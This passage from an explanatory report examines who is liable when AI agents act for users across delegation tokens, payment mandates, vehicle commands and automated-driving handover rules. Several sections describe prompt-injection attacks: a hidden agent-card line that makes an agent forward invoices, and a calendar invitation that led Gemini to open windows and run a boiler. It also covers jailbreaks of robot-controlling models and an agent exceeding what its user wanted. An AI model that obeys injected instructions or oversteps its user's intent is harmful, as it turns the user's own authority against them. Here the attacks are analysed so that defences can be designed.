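| Expiry (`exp`) | 8:45 | 8:20 | 8:11 |
| Maya's two limits | In her instruction, outside the token | In the text of the A2A message, if her agent includes them | Absent |

Every token is valid, and the last one accurately records who acted for whom. But Maya's limits never entered the credentials, because the login service reduced her approval to `bookings.write`, which cannot express an amount or a condition about roads. The limits then existed only as text, and the shop's agent dropped them when it turned that text into a command containing a time, an entrance and a fee. The booking service checked whether the token allowed a booking and found that it did.

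The nested list of actors doesn't solve this problem. Under RFC 8693, the booking service must base its access decision on the main fields and the current actor, while earlier actors are "informational only". The service can record that Maya's agent took part, which may be useful evidence later, but it can't use that fact in the decision. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one, so if Maya cancels the first token, the third may keep working until it expires. RFC 8693 suggests narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, and in one of its examples the new token lasts for one minute.

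Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry structured conditions such as a maximum amount. If the booking service supports the extension, its software could enforce the £20 limit. The limit on the entrance is harder to enforce because a tyre shop's booking service doesn't know which roads Maya's car can drive, so it could not check that condition even if it received it. The carmaker could check it, but it is not part of this exchange.

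The example also optimistically assumes one shared login service. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across organisations. *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, also by McGuinness, describes systems that infer delegation from context or from the identity of the client program. Two companies could infer different things from the same token.

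Under the "Downstream Principle" that Burgess (2026) proposes in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, whoever receives a request along such a chain is responsible for accepting it and acting on it, because the recipient could have refused. The shop would then be responsible for how its agent interpreted the message, and the booking service for carrying out the command. The rule rightly directs attention to the people who run the receiving systems, who might otherwise blame the sender for everything. But it is hard to fault the booking service for breaking a limit it never received. Burgess also gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the chain, although Maya can see very little of it.

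### Payment mandates

Payment companies have tried to keep the user's limits attached to the transaction through mandates, which are signed records of what someone has authorised. Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal run mandates as a separate layer alongside A2A, so an agent can follow A2A without using them.

Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in 2025. If Maya is present, the shop signs a cart that lists the goods and the price, and she approves it by signing with a key on her device. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a product, a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may then complete a purchase that meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The signatures prove what the shop offered and that Maya's key approved either that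 offer or the conditions for a later one.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, released in 2026, links several signatures. The card issuer signs a credential that connects the user to their key. The user signs an instruction that includes its limits and the key of the agent allowed to carry it out. If the agent buys something in the user's absence, it signs the final order. Anyone who receives the relevant parts can check that the authorized agent placed the order and compare the order with the user's limits. The shop needs to see the order and the card network needs to see the payment, and the format can hide unneeded details from each.

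Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from 2025, is mainly meant to help online shops distinguish approved agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its web requests with its own private key, and the shop checks the signature using a public key from a directory of approved agents. The signature covers the shop's web address and the time, so a stolen request is hard to reuse elsewhere or later. The signature proves which registered agent sent the request, but does not by itself prove what the user wanted.

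None of these signatures shows that the purchase was sensible. If Maya signs a mandate for four tyres under £400, the signatures are all valid even if her agent buys the wrong size, she approves the cart without reading it, or somebody else uses her unlocked phone. Whether she gets her money back may then depend on her bank's terms. A mandate that records the fee and the price also would not stop the agent from agreeing to an unsuitable entrance, because agreeing to one is not a payment.

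### An agent tricked into using its authority for someone else

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to a folder of accounting files. A user who had no right to change the company's billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the billing records. Hardy called this problem the "confused deputy".

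Prompt injection makes AI agents especially prone to this problem. Suppose Maya's agent is allowed to read her email and send messages. An attacker adds a hidden line to an agent card, instructing any agent that reads it to forward the user's latest invoices. If the model follows this instruction, the email service receives a valid token from the right agent for an action Maya permits, so it has no basis for rejecting the request.

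Both protocols block some versions of the attack. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on, so a dishonest tool provider can't take Maya's token for one service and use it at another that follows the rule. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their registration credentials with a different authorisation server. The A2A specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because any agent in a chain could read credentials passed through it.

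These rules protect against a credential turning up in the wrong place, so they don't prevent the invoice attack, in which the agent uses the right credential to follow a command in a stranger's text. The agent provider could reduce the risk by giving the agent less access while it reads such text, or by asking Maya before the agent sends anything to a new address. Model developers train their models to ignore such commands, but this does not always work.

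The attacker is the obvious person to blame but may be impossible to find. Under the economic analysis of delegation rights described earlier, the agent provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authority. This action was within the authority recorded in the token but well outside anything Maya wanted, so the provider's responsibility depends on whether the token or Maya's wishes define the agent's authority. A court or a contract would have to settle that.

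### Which agent acted

A token's `act` field can name an agent, but RFC 8693 does not specify what should count as one. The name could refer to a provider's whole service, to Maya's personal agent, or to a temporary copy that runs for ten seconds to compare tyre prices.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an offer to speed up their home internet. The user's agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents to examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. An agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it, and the cheap agents no longer exist.

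The three scholars separate "thin" identification, which connects each action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which distinguishes the AI agents from one another as actors with stable, coherent goals. The cyclist in Maya's case mainly needs the thin kind. If all 17 copies belong to one agent provider, the cyclist only has to show that one of them sent the command to have a claim against that company. Investigators may need to find the particular copy to learn why it happened, which is harder if the provider gives every copy the same name.

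The case for thick identification is that people review too few of an agent's decisions for human liability to always prevent harm. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. Their reasons are practical and do not depend on whether AI is conscious. A penalty works only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved or on others that share its goals, which is hard to arrange when copies of an agent can split, merge and disappear.

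The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each official action would need a digital certificate that traces it to the owners. A managing agent could give its subordinates narrower permissions. Because agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, managing agents would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like single actors and respond to the prospect of paying damages.

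The first half of this proposal resembles a delegation credential with a registered owner behind it, and it could work with agents much like today's. The second half depends on agents that hold goals over long periods and change their behaviour to protect a company's assets. Injuries are also a problem, because an agent needs a certificate to sign a contract for an A-corp but can cause an accident without one unless target systems refuse uncertified commands. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates.

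### Current standards work

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up agent identity in a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026). The paper describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could be applied to AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify, authorise and audit agents, limit prompt injection, and stop people from later denying an action. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

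NIST has since published guidance in several parts. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The work was still in progress on 10 November, when Galluzzo's conference session covered the public feedback and NIST's next steps.

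Many other organisations are writing standards, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the OpenID Foundation. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than their similar-sounding projects suggest. McGuinness's proposal for naming agents consistently in tokens is an individual's draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed. Governments also need to identify their own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for doing so.

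## Agents that command devices and vehicles

When Maya's agent sent the new destination to her car, the carmaker's API received a valid command. Until then, a mistake could have cost her £60 or sent her to the wrong door. This command could change the path of a moving car, so a mistake could injure someone, and an injury can't be undone by cancelling, as a booking can.

### Three levels of control

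Agents vary in how much control they have over a machine's movement. At the lowest level, the AI model chooses only which fixed function to request, such as unlocking a door or turning on the heating, and when to request it. *Vehicle Commands*, Tesla's documentation for outside developers, lists dozens of these functions. Tesla's engineers designed each one in advance and could test it with the car parked, moving or charging.

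At the next level, the agent sets a goal and the machine's own controller works out how to reach it. Grok, the assistant in Tesla's cars, can add stops and change the route during a drive, according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the driver has switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's software for steering and braking under a driver's supervision, the car then drives the new route itself. In July 2026, Tesla was developing a way for drivers to direct FSD through Grok in ordinary speech, for example by telling it to turn left at the next stop sign, but had not announced a release date.

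At the highest level, the model controls the motors. The robot maker Figure introduced such a system, Helix, for its humanoid robots in February 2025. One part of Helix interprets camera images and a spoken instruction several times a second. Another part turns the result into movements of the arms, hands and torso 200 times a second, without anyone having written or tested each movement individually.

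| What the agent controls | Who decides the movement | What the machine's maker can prevent | What the agent provider can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed function | The maker, in advance | It can block the function whenever the machine is in an unsafe state. | It can stop the agent from choosing the wrong function or moment. |
| A goal | The machine's controller | It can reject goals that the controller can't reach safely. | It can check that the goal suits the user's situation. |
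| The motors | The model, from moment to moment | It can limit speed and force, and fit a stop button. | It can prevent most other errors, but only through training and testing. |

Users are less able to intervene as an agent gains more control over a machine. A user can decide whether to approve a request to unlock her car, but if a robot's arm swings towards her, she can only press the stop button or get out of the way.

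The same command can also have different effects depending on who or what is driving. When Maya drives the car herself, a new destination only changes what the navigation screen shows, and she decides whether to follow it. When her automated driving system is on, the car drives toward the new destination.

### Homes and cars that accept commands in 2026

In April 2026, Google began adding its Gemini assistant to cars that run its built-in software. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, gives the example of a driver who says it is foggy and freezing, prompting Gemini to turn on the heat and the defroster. The first cars to get Gemini included General Motors models from 2022 onwards, according to HotHardware's *Google Expands Gemini AI to Cars With Built-In Android*, and Polestars, according to S&P Global's *Polestar starts rolling out Gemini in models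 with Google built-in*. Both rollouts began in the United States. On a help page, Google warns drivers against relying on Gemini for "safety-related matters while driving", which arguably include clearing a fogged windscreen.

Tesla has moved in the same direction. Its Grok assistant could not control any part of the car when it arrived in July 2025, but a year later it could adjust the climate and open the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update*. Owners can also connect outside agents. The developer mvanhorn advertises an add-on, *tesla*, that gives a general-purpose agent 66 vehicle commands, including navigation.

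Waymo separates the AI assistant in its driverless taxis from the Waymo Driver, the system that drives them. Passengers in its Ojai vehicles can ask Gemini to change the cabin temperature, but Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that Gemini operates "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver".

Google offers Gemini for Home in 19 countries, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. A person can combine several commands, such as 9to5Google's example of turning on all the lights except the kitchen's and locking the front door. Home Assistant, an open-source platform that links devices from many manufacturers, can act as an MCP server, so a general assistant such as Claude Desktop can control the lights.

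### One command from the agent to the motor

Suppose Maya drives a Tesla and asks her agent to open the charge port, the motorised flap over the charging socket. The command passes through six stages:

1. **The agent.** The model picks the command from the tools it has. The agent provider can leave the command out or make the agent ask Maya first.
2. **The signing program.** This adds a digital signature, using a private key. The car will accept the signature only if Maya has installed the matching "virtual key". The setup instructions in Home Assistant's *Tesla Fleet* do this over Bluetooth, so somebody has to be near the car.
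3. **Tesla's servers.** Tesla refuses the request if the access token has expired, the token lacks the right scope, Maya has withdrawn the app's access, or the car has turned off remote access.
4. **The car's permission check.** The car rejects an unsigned command. Most business vehicles, and Model S and X cars from before 2021, don't need the signing program.
5. **The safety interlock.** An interlock is a rule that blocks a movement in an unsafe state. The charge port stays shut if the car is out of park or in car-wash mode.
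6. **The motor.** It opens the flap. By this stage only a mechanical fault or an obstruction would stop it.

Stages two to four establish who may give the command. Of the checks outside the agent, only the interlock depends on what the car is doing, and its conditions vary by command. The car must be in park before an app can sound the horn or flash the headlights. To close the windows, an app must usually show that the user is nearby. Tesla lists no such condition for sending a destination, so a moving car could accept a new destination from an app.

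That made sense when a person always did the driving, since drivers often change their destination mid-trip and can ignore a bad route. The car's driving software may also check the route later, but if it doesn't, an automated car could start a route that it can't finish by itself.

Smart-home companies can require extra verification for a command in some situations and not in others. Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes how a device maker can require it before Google Assistant opens a door, but skip it when the owner's key fob is nearby. Google recommends a PIN for security devices. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* describes a home hub that lets the owner choose which locks, alarms and garage doors need a PIN.

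### Outside content that opened the windows

As with the invoice attack, permission checks don't stop prompt injection, because the command still comes from the authorized agent. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with household devices in *Invitation Is All You Need!* They hid instructions in a calendar invitation, then asked Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming meetings. Gemini opened the windows in an apartment, switched on the boiler and operated the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices.

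These were three of the study's 14 attacks, and most of the others targeted messages or personal data. The researchers rated each attack by its likelihood and by the worst of its financial, operational, privacy and safety effects. They rated opening the windows "critical" overall because of its effect on privacy, and rated the boiler and lights attacks "high". For safety alone, they scored opening the windows one step lower, as "severe", because a burglar could climb in. They reserved the top safety score for threats to life, such as hijacking a moving car, which they did not try.

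The paper puts 73% of the threats at "high" or above, but ten of the 14 threats it lists have those ratings, or about 71%. The ratings reflect the researchers' judgment of how easy the attacks were. An attacker needed only a computer and the victim's email address. The researchers did not measure how often criminals use these attacks.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its reply, although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. It still treated the fixes as a priority, adding confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimated that their own proposed defences would cut the risk to "medium" for the windows and "low" for the boiler and lights. They based this estimate on the skill and equipment an attacker would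 then need, and did not repeat the attacks against those defences.

Google supplied both the model and the agent, so it had the best chance of stopping the commands. The maker of the window motor could have required a PIN, but it received a normal request from the owner's account.

Assistants in cars are gaining access to the same kinds of content. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) reports that Google is bringing Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on a user's other Google apps, to cars. On Apple's CarPlay, Gemini can read the driver's email with permission, according to *Google's Gemini AI Assistant Now Works On Apple CarPlay* (Dnistran). An assistant that reads strangers' messages and can reroute the car has the two capabilities that the attack on the windows required.

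### Tests of models directing robots

Models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. In October 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Butter-Bench, in which language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner through errands that build up to delivering butter to someone in an office. The models set the destinations, and the robot's own software turned the wheels. Andon Labs tested six models, with five attempts at each task. The best model completed 40% of its attempts, while people directing the robot averaged 95%. The models had particular trouble with routes of several steps and with social behavior, such as waiting until the person had taken the butter.

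In 2024, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried to trick the models controlling a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a robot dog into accepting dangerous tasks. In many of their tests, every attempt succeeded.

Newer models may do better on both tests. But even a perfect score would be little help in understanding Maya's accident, because her agent reached the goal it had set and nobody was trying to trick it.

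### Valid commands in a dangerous sequence

A system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. As the legs unfolded, their sensors registered a jolt, and the software treated that signal as a touchdown. It shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The engineers knew the sensors could produce such a signal, and the software met its requirements, but those requirements did not cover how the software should handle the signal.

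Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, helped develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such problems. For each command, an analyst works out when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Testing the charge port or the horn alone would miss most hazards that depend on the order of commands.

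In Maya's case, the danger is the timing. Suppose her car is travelling at 50 km/h when it receives the new destination, and 300 metres ahead the new route turns off the roads where the car can drive itself. The car will reach that turning in about 22 seconds. In that time, it has to work out the new route, find that it can't drive the whole way itself, and get Maya's attention while the agent is putting its own requests on a screen in front of her.

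If the agent had sent the same destination while the car was parked, Maya could have learned from the car before she left that she would have to drive the last stretch. If the agent had held its questions until the car stopped, she might have responded sooner. The shop has no access to the car's speed, the agent may not have data on where automated driving ends, and the car gets no notice that the agent is about to ask her something. Each could pass its own safety tests. The rules for automated driving separately determine who has to drive once the car requires a handover.

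Household devices can be just as dangerous in combination. An agent might start a petrol car remotely to warm it up, then close the garage door because the house is getting cold. Both are everyday commands, but together they can fill the garage with carbon monoxide. The carmaker and the door maker each see only one of the commands. The agent provider is the only company whose software handles both, so it has the best chance of noticing the danger.

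An agent's model can't yet be relied on to take safety precautions. IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents in 161 simulated household scenarios and checked whether they took each precaution at the right point, such as before or after a risky step. Leading models often missed precautions. Prompting them to think about safety helped, but often kept them from finishing the task.

### Limits outside the model and what they cost

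The simplest protection is a short list of allowed commands. Through Home Assistant, a language model can access only the devices the owner has exposed to it, and it can't perform administrative tasks. The owner can also write a script, a fixed series of steps that the model can start as a single tool. A script for warming the car could open the garage door first and stop if the door doesn't move. But the owner has to anticipate the danger, and Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that without a good description the model can't determine when to use the script, or even that it exists.

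Limiting an agent to a short list of actions also removes functions that people want. In August 2025, a Google specialist told ElPell, in *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, that Gemini could not open a garage door from a smartwatch because it blocked actions that might compromise home security. One suggested alternative was to switch back to the older Google Assistant, which still allowed these actions but would leave the user without the protection of the block.

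Limits on state and speed are harder to get around, because the machine enforces them whatever the agent sends. But they depend on accurate sensors and can be too broad. If Maya's car accepted new destinations only in park, the agent could not have rerouted it on the move, but a passenger who needed a hospital could not have done so either. Under a narrower rule, the car would accept a new destination while moving only if it could drive the whole route itself. Otherwise, it would keep to the old route until it had stopped safely or Maya had taken over. The carmaker would have to compute the route before accepting the command and keep its map of permitted roads up to date.

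Checks that don't depend on the model can cover sequences of commands as well as single ones. Nassi and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm each tool after the first when an agent uses several at once. A person who asked for lights and a locked door in one sentence might then have to approve the lock separately. They also favour simple fixed rules over another AI model because such rules are harder for attackers to fool, but fixed rules miss combinations that nobody wrote a rule for. Catching the garage case would require live information from both the car and the door. Two manufacturers would therefore have to share data about when people are at home, and someone would have to run the service and answer for its mistakes.

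The researchers also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, and an option to undo an action. Both suit a window, because the owner can close it again. The researchers left the countdown out of their risk estimates because it relies on the user to stop the attack. In Maya's car, it would have added another timed request to the screen during the same 22 seconds.

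## Handover rules in automated driving

Maya's car received the new destination about 22 seconds before it reached the turning. Handover rules determine how much of an interval like that the car does the driving for, when the person inside has to take over, and what the car must do if she doesn't.

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a person drives with the system's help. From level 3, the system does all the driving while it is on. At level 3, which is the level of Maya's car, a person must take over on request. At level 4, the system can reach a safe stop by itself within its permitted conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

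### Ten seconds under UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first international regulation for level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway or similar road. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a British call for evidence, calls its 10-second rule a "de facto international benchmark". A handover under the regulation runs like this:

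1. **0 seconds.** The car issues a transition demand, with visible and audible warnings, and continues to drive.
2. **By 4 seconds.** If the person has not responded, the car makes the warnings stronger.
3. **10 seconds at the earliest.** If there is still no response, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
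4. **Standstill.** From 50 km/h, braking at that limit takes about 3.5 seconds. The person can take over at any point before the car stops.

The 10 seconds are not guaranteed. After a severe failure of the car or its driving system, the manoeuvre may start at once.

The regulation also distinguishes planned events from unplanned ones. A motorway exit on the route is a planned event, so the car must issue its demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, which the car could not have known about, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. When an agent changes the destination during a drive, an exit that the car could have planned for an hour earlier becomes unexpected.

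If the planned-event rule applied to Maya's car, 300 metres from the turning at 50 km/h, ten seconds of driving would take it 139 metres and braking at the limit another 24. The car would therefore have to issue its demand at least 163 metres before the turning to be able to stop in time. That would leave it just under 10 seconds to work out the new route and detect that it couldn't drive all of it. The car could also stay on the old road and miss the turning, which would leave more time for the handover but might make Maya late for her tyre appointment.

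Regulation 157 limits these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate oncoming traffic, so a car approved only under it should rarely be driving itself near a cyclist. Maya's car probably has a broader approval, which makes the newer rules more relevant to her.

### How quickly people take over, and how well they then drive

In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested people in a driving simulator who did a task on a tablet while the car drove itself. The drivers then had to take over with either 5 or 7 seconds left before the car would reach an obstacle. Drivers with 5 seconds braked or steered after about 2 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds after about 3. The group with less time reacted sooner but drove worse, braking more and checking the traffic around them less often.

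Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time in 2019 and found an average of just under three seconds. People were slower when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, as Maya was when she answered questions on a screen. They were quicker when the situation was urgent.

Many of the experiments tested emergencies, so averages that make 10 seconds look generous may not apply to calmer handovers, such as those before a motorway exit. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, then at the University of Southampton, tested calmer handovers in a 2017 study. They put 26 people in a simulated automated car, where they sometimes watched the road and sometimes read. When the car asked them to take over, with no hazard ahead, they took between 3.2 and 21 seconds if they had been reading, with a median of 6.1. The median was shorter when they had been watching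 the road, at 4.6 seconds, but the slowest response took nearly 26.

Drivers also need time after taking the wheel to check their surroundings and speed and to steady the car. In a 2018 simulator study by Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues, 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to have looked at a mirror and the speedometer. In a 2014 study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds returned drivers to manual control either at regular intervals or after they had looked away from the road for a while. Drivers in both conditions needed about 35 to 40 seconds to hold a stable position in their lane.

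The volunteers in these simulator studies knew they were in an experiment and couldn't get hurt. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers might have taken over faster if the car's request had sounded urgent. The studies also mostly used distractions that a driver can put down, such as a newspaper, whereas an agent waiting for an answer may interrupt the driver again by repeating its question.

Even so, the results suggest that 10 seconds is enough for most people to get their hands on the wheel, but not for the slowest, and not for many people to understand the traffic around them. A 10-second limit is tolerable if the car only starts to stop itself when the time runs out, but harder to defend if the person becomes answerable for the driving at that point.

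### Regulation No. 185 and its companion

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general, including those in lorries and buses. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains matching safety requirements and comes under a 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, once such a regulation is adopted, members of the 1998 treaty should begin bringing all or part of it into national law, or explain in writing why they can't.

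Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, also expected January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News (2026) expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer.

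An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. To show this, the manufacturer submits a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. According to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the approach relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests.

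The same approach applies to handover times. The Department for Transport reported in late 2025 that the draft set no minimum transition period and left each manufacturer to justify its own. The adopted version very probably does the same. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions changes to "fallback requirements" before the vote, but the site's itemised list shows only a change of terms, from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", and adds no number of seconds. Proposals written after the vote still refer to the "time available for transition" without giving a number.

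Rules can reasonably omit a minimum handover time, because a car whose exit is five minutes away can give far more than 10 seconds' warning, and manufacturers might treat a legal minimum as a target. But without a minimum, a driver or a court has no common figure to check a car against, and the company that chooses the period also runs the tests that support it. Draft guidance asks manufacturers to test a range of people who resemble the system's likely users, not just engineers, and encourages them to explain the number of participants they chose. The guidance creates no new obligations, and the forum is not due to vote on it until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

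For a meeting in October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed more detailed handover rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Several bear on Maya's case:

- If there is too little time for a safe handover, the car should go straight to a safe stop and not begin a handover at all.
- If the time runs out and the person is not suitably engaged, the car should end the handover and stop safely.
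- The car should give up control gradually as the person takes over, and take it back if this is becoming unsafe.
- The car should suspend any non-driving activities that it had allowed only because it was driving itself.

The proposal of the first two rules suggests that the adopted text is unclear or incomplete about what happens when a person responds late. China's national standard, published in July 2026, is more explicit. It requires a level 3 car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

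In July 2026, the UN experts also postponed further work on collisions to which an automated system may have contributed by where it stopped the car. This leaves open a question that could decide a case like the cyclist's.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The UN regulations set requirements for vehicles and leave countries to decide when the person inside has committed an offence. The UK Parliament did so for Great Britain in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under section 46, a user-in-charge is a person who, while an authorised automated vehicle's self-driving feature is on, is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, but does not have to watch the road.

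Section 7 requires ministers to make rules for the transition demand. So far as is reasonably practicable, these rules must ensure that:

- anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
- the transition period is long enough for her to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car continues to drive itself safely and legally during that period;
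- the car alerts her again when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over by then.

The Act doesn't fix the length of the transition period. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked whether to set a minimum and whether different situations need different handovers.

Under section 47, the user-in-charge does not commit offences such as careless driving or speeding that arise from how the car drives while the feature is on. She also keeps this immunity if the car hands back control in a situation that no careful and competent driver could have rescued. But she remains liable for offences unrelated to how the car is driven, such as drink-driving or having no licence.

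Section 48 ends the immunity when the transition period ends, if the car issued its demand according to the rules. But the immunity continues if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely, as required, with a person who hasn't responded.

Section 51 then determines who must prove what.

| When the alleged offence takes place | Is the user-in-charge immune? | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
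| Before the transition period ends | Yes | She must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. |
| After it ends, and the car meets its safe-stopping rules | No | The prosecution must prove the offence in the ordinary way. |
| After it ends, and the car breaches those rules | Yes, if the breach led to the offence | She must produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. |
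| After she takes control | Yes for what the car did earlier, unless her own poor driving contributed | She must prove that she had been the user-in-charge when the car did it. |

The lighter burden in the third row makes sense because a person who was not watching the road may know little about why her car stopped as it did.

Two kinds of organisation take on responsibilities that a human driver would otherwise have. The first is the *authorised self-driving entity*, which every authorised vehicle must have and which has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle driving safely and legally. This entity could be the carmaker or the company that developed the driving system, and it must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. Regulators can act against it if the car breaks the rules of the road while driving itself.

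Some vehicles will have features that work without anyone in the driving seat. A licensed *no-user-in-charge operator* must oversee their journeys and has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. One company can be both the entity and the operator. If Maya had been riding in such a vehicle, she would have been a passenger, with no transition demand to answer.

Most of this is not yet operating. The Act became law in May 2024, but ministers can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Much of the detail, including the transition period, depends on secondary legislation. The government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. Until ministers authorise a car, nobody in it can be a user-in-charge, and the person at the wheel is its driver, however much of the driving the car does.

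### Maya's late response, with a safe stop and an unsafe one

Suppose the scheme is running, ministers have authorised Maya's car, and the transition period is 10 seconds. The car issues a proper demand that Maya take over, but she is still answering her agent and reaches for the wheel after 13 seconds.

In the first version, the car stops safely. At 10 seconds it sounds the final alert, switches on its hazard lights and slows gently in its lane. At 12 seconds, a cyclist following too closely rides into the back of the car. Maya's immunity ended two seconds before the collision, and the car has not breached its rules, so the exception doesn't help her.

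That doesn't make Maya guilty. Section 49 treats her as the driver in law, but does not attribute the car's behaviour to her if she did not in fact bring it about. This is narrower than the Department for Transport's summary, which describes the user-in-charge as responsible for the vehicle's driving after the transition period, including the consequences of not taking over. A prosecutor could argue that spending 13 seconds ignoring a clear demand to take over was itself careless driving. Maya could reply that the car did the braking, that it braked safely, and that the cyclist was too close. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments.

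In the second version, the car brakes hard at 10 seconds and stops across a cycle lane without its hazard lights on, and the cyclist hits its side. If this breached the rules on dealing safely with an unresponsive person, and the breach led to the alleged offence, Maya is immune even though she responded late. She would need some evidence of the breach, and most of it would be in the car's driving data recorder. The authorised self-driving entity would then come under scrutiny.

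The hard cases lie between these two. The exception depends on whether the car breached its requirements, and a car can meet them and still injure someone. If the rules allowed a stop in that position, Maya would have no immunity, even though most people would call the stop unsafe.

The late change of route could also help her if it meant that the car gave her only six seconds, because its demand might then not have met the rules. In that case her immunity would not have ended under section 48, but she would have to prove this herself. If she had seized the wheel after eight seconds and swerved into the cyclist, the court would compare her steering with that of a careful and competent driver in the same circumstances. The simulator studies could be relevant to that comparison, because they show how badly ordinary people can drive just after a handover.

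All of this concerns criminal liability. The cyclist's compensation, which an insurer may have to pay first, depends on other rules.

### How Germany treats the same person

Under Germany's 2017 law on automated driving, the person who switches the system on remains the driver, even while the car steers. She may turn her attention away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals. She must also take over if it should be obvious to her that the system can no longer be used as intended.

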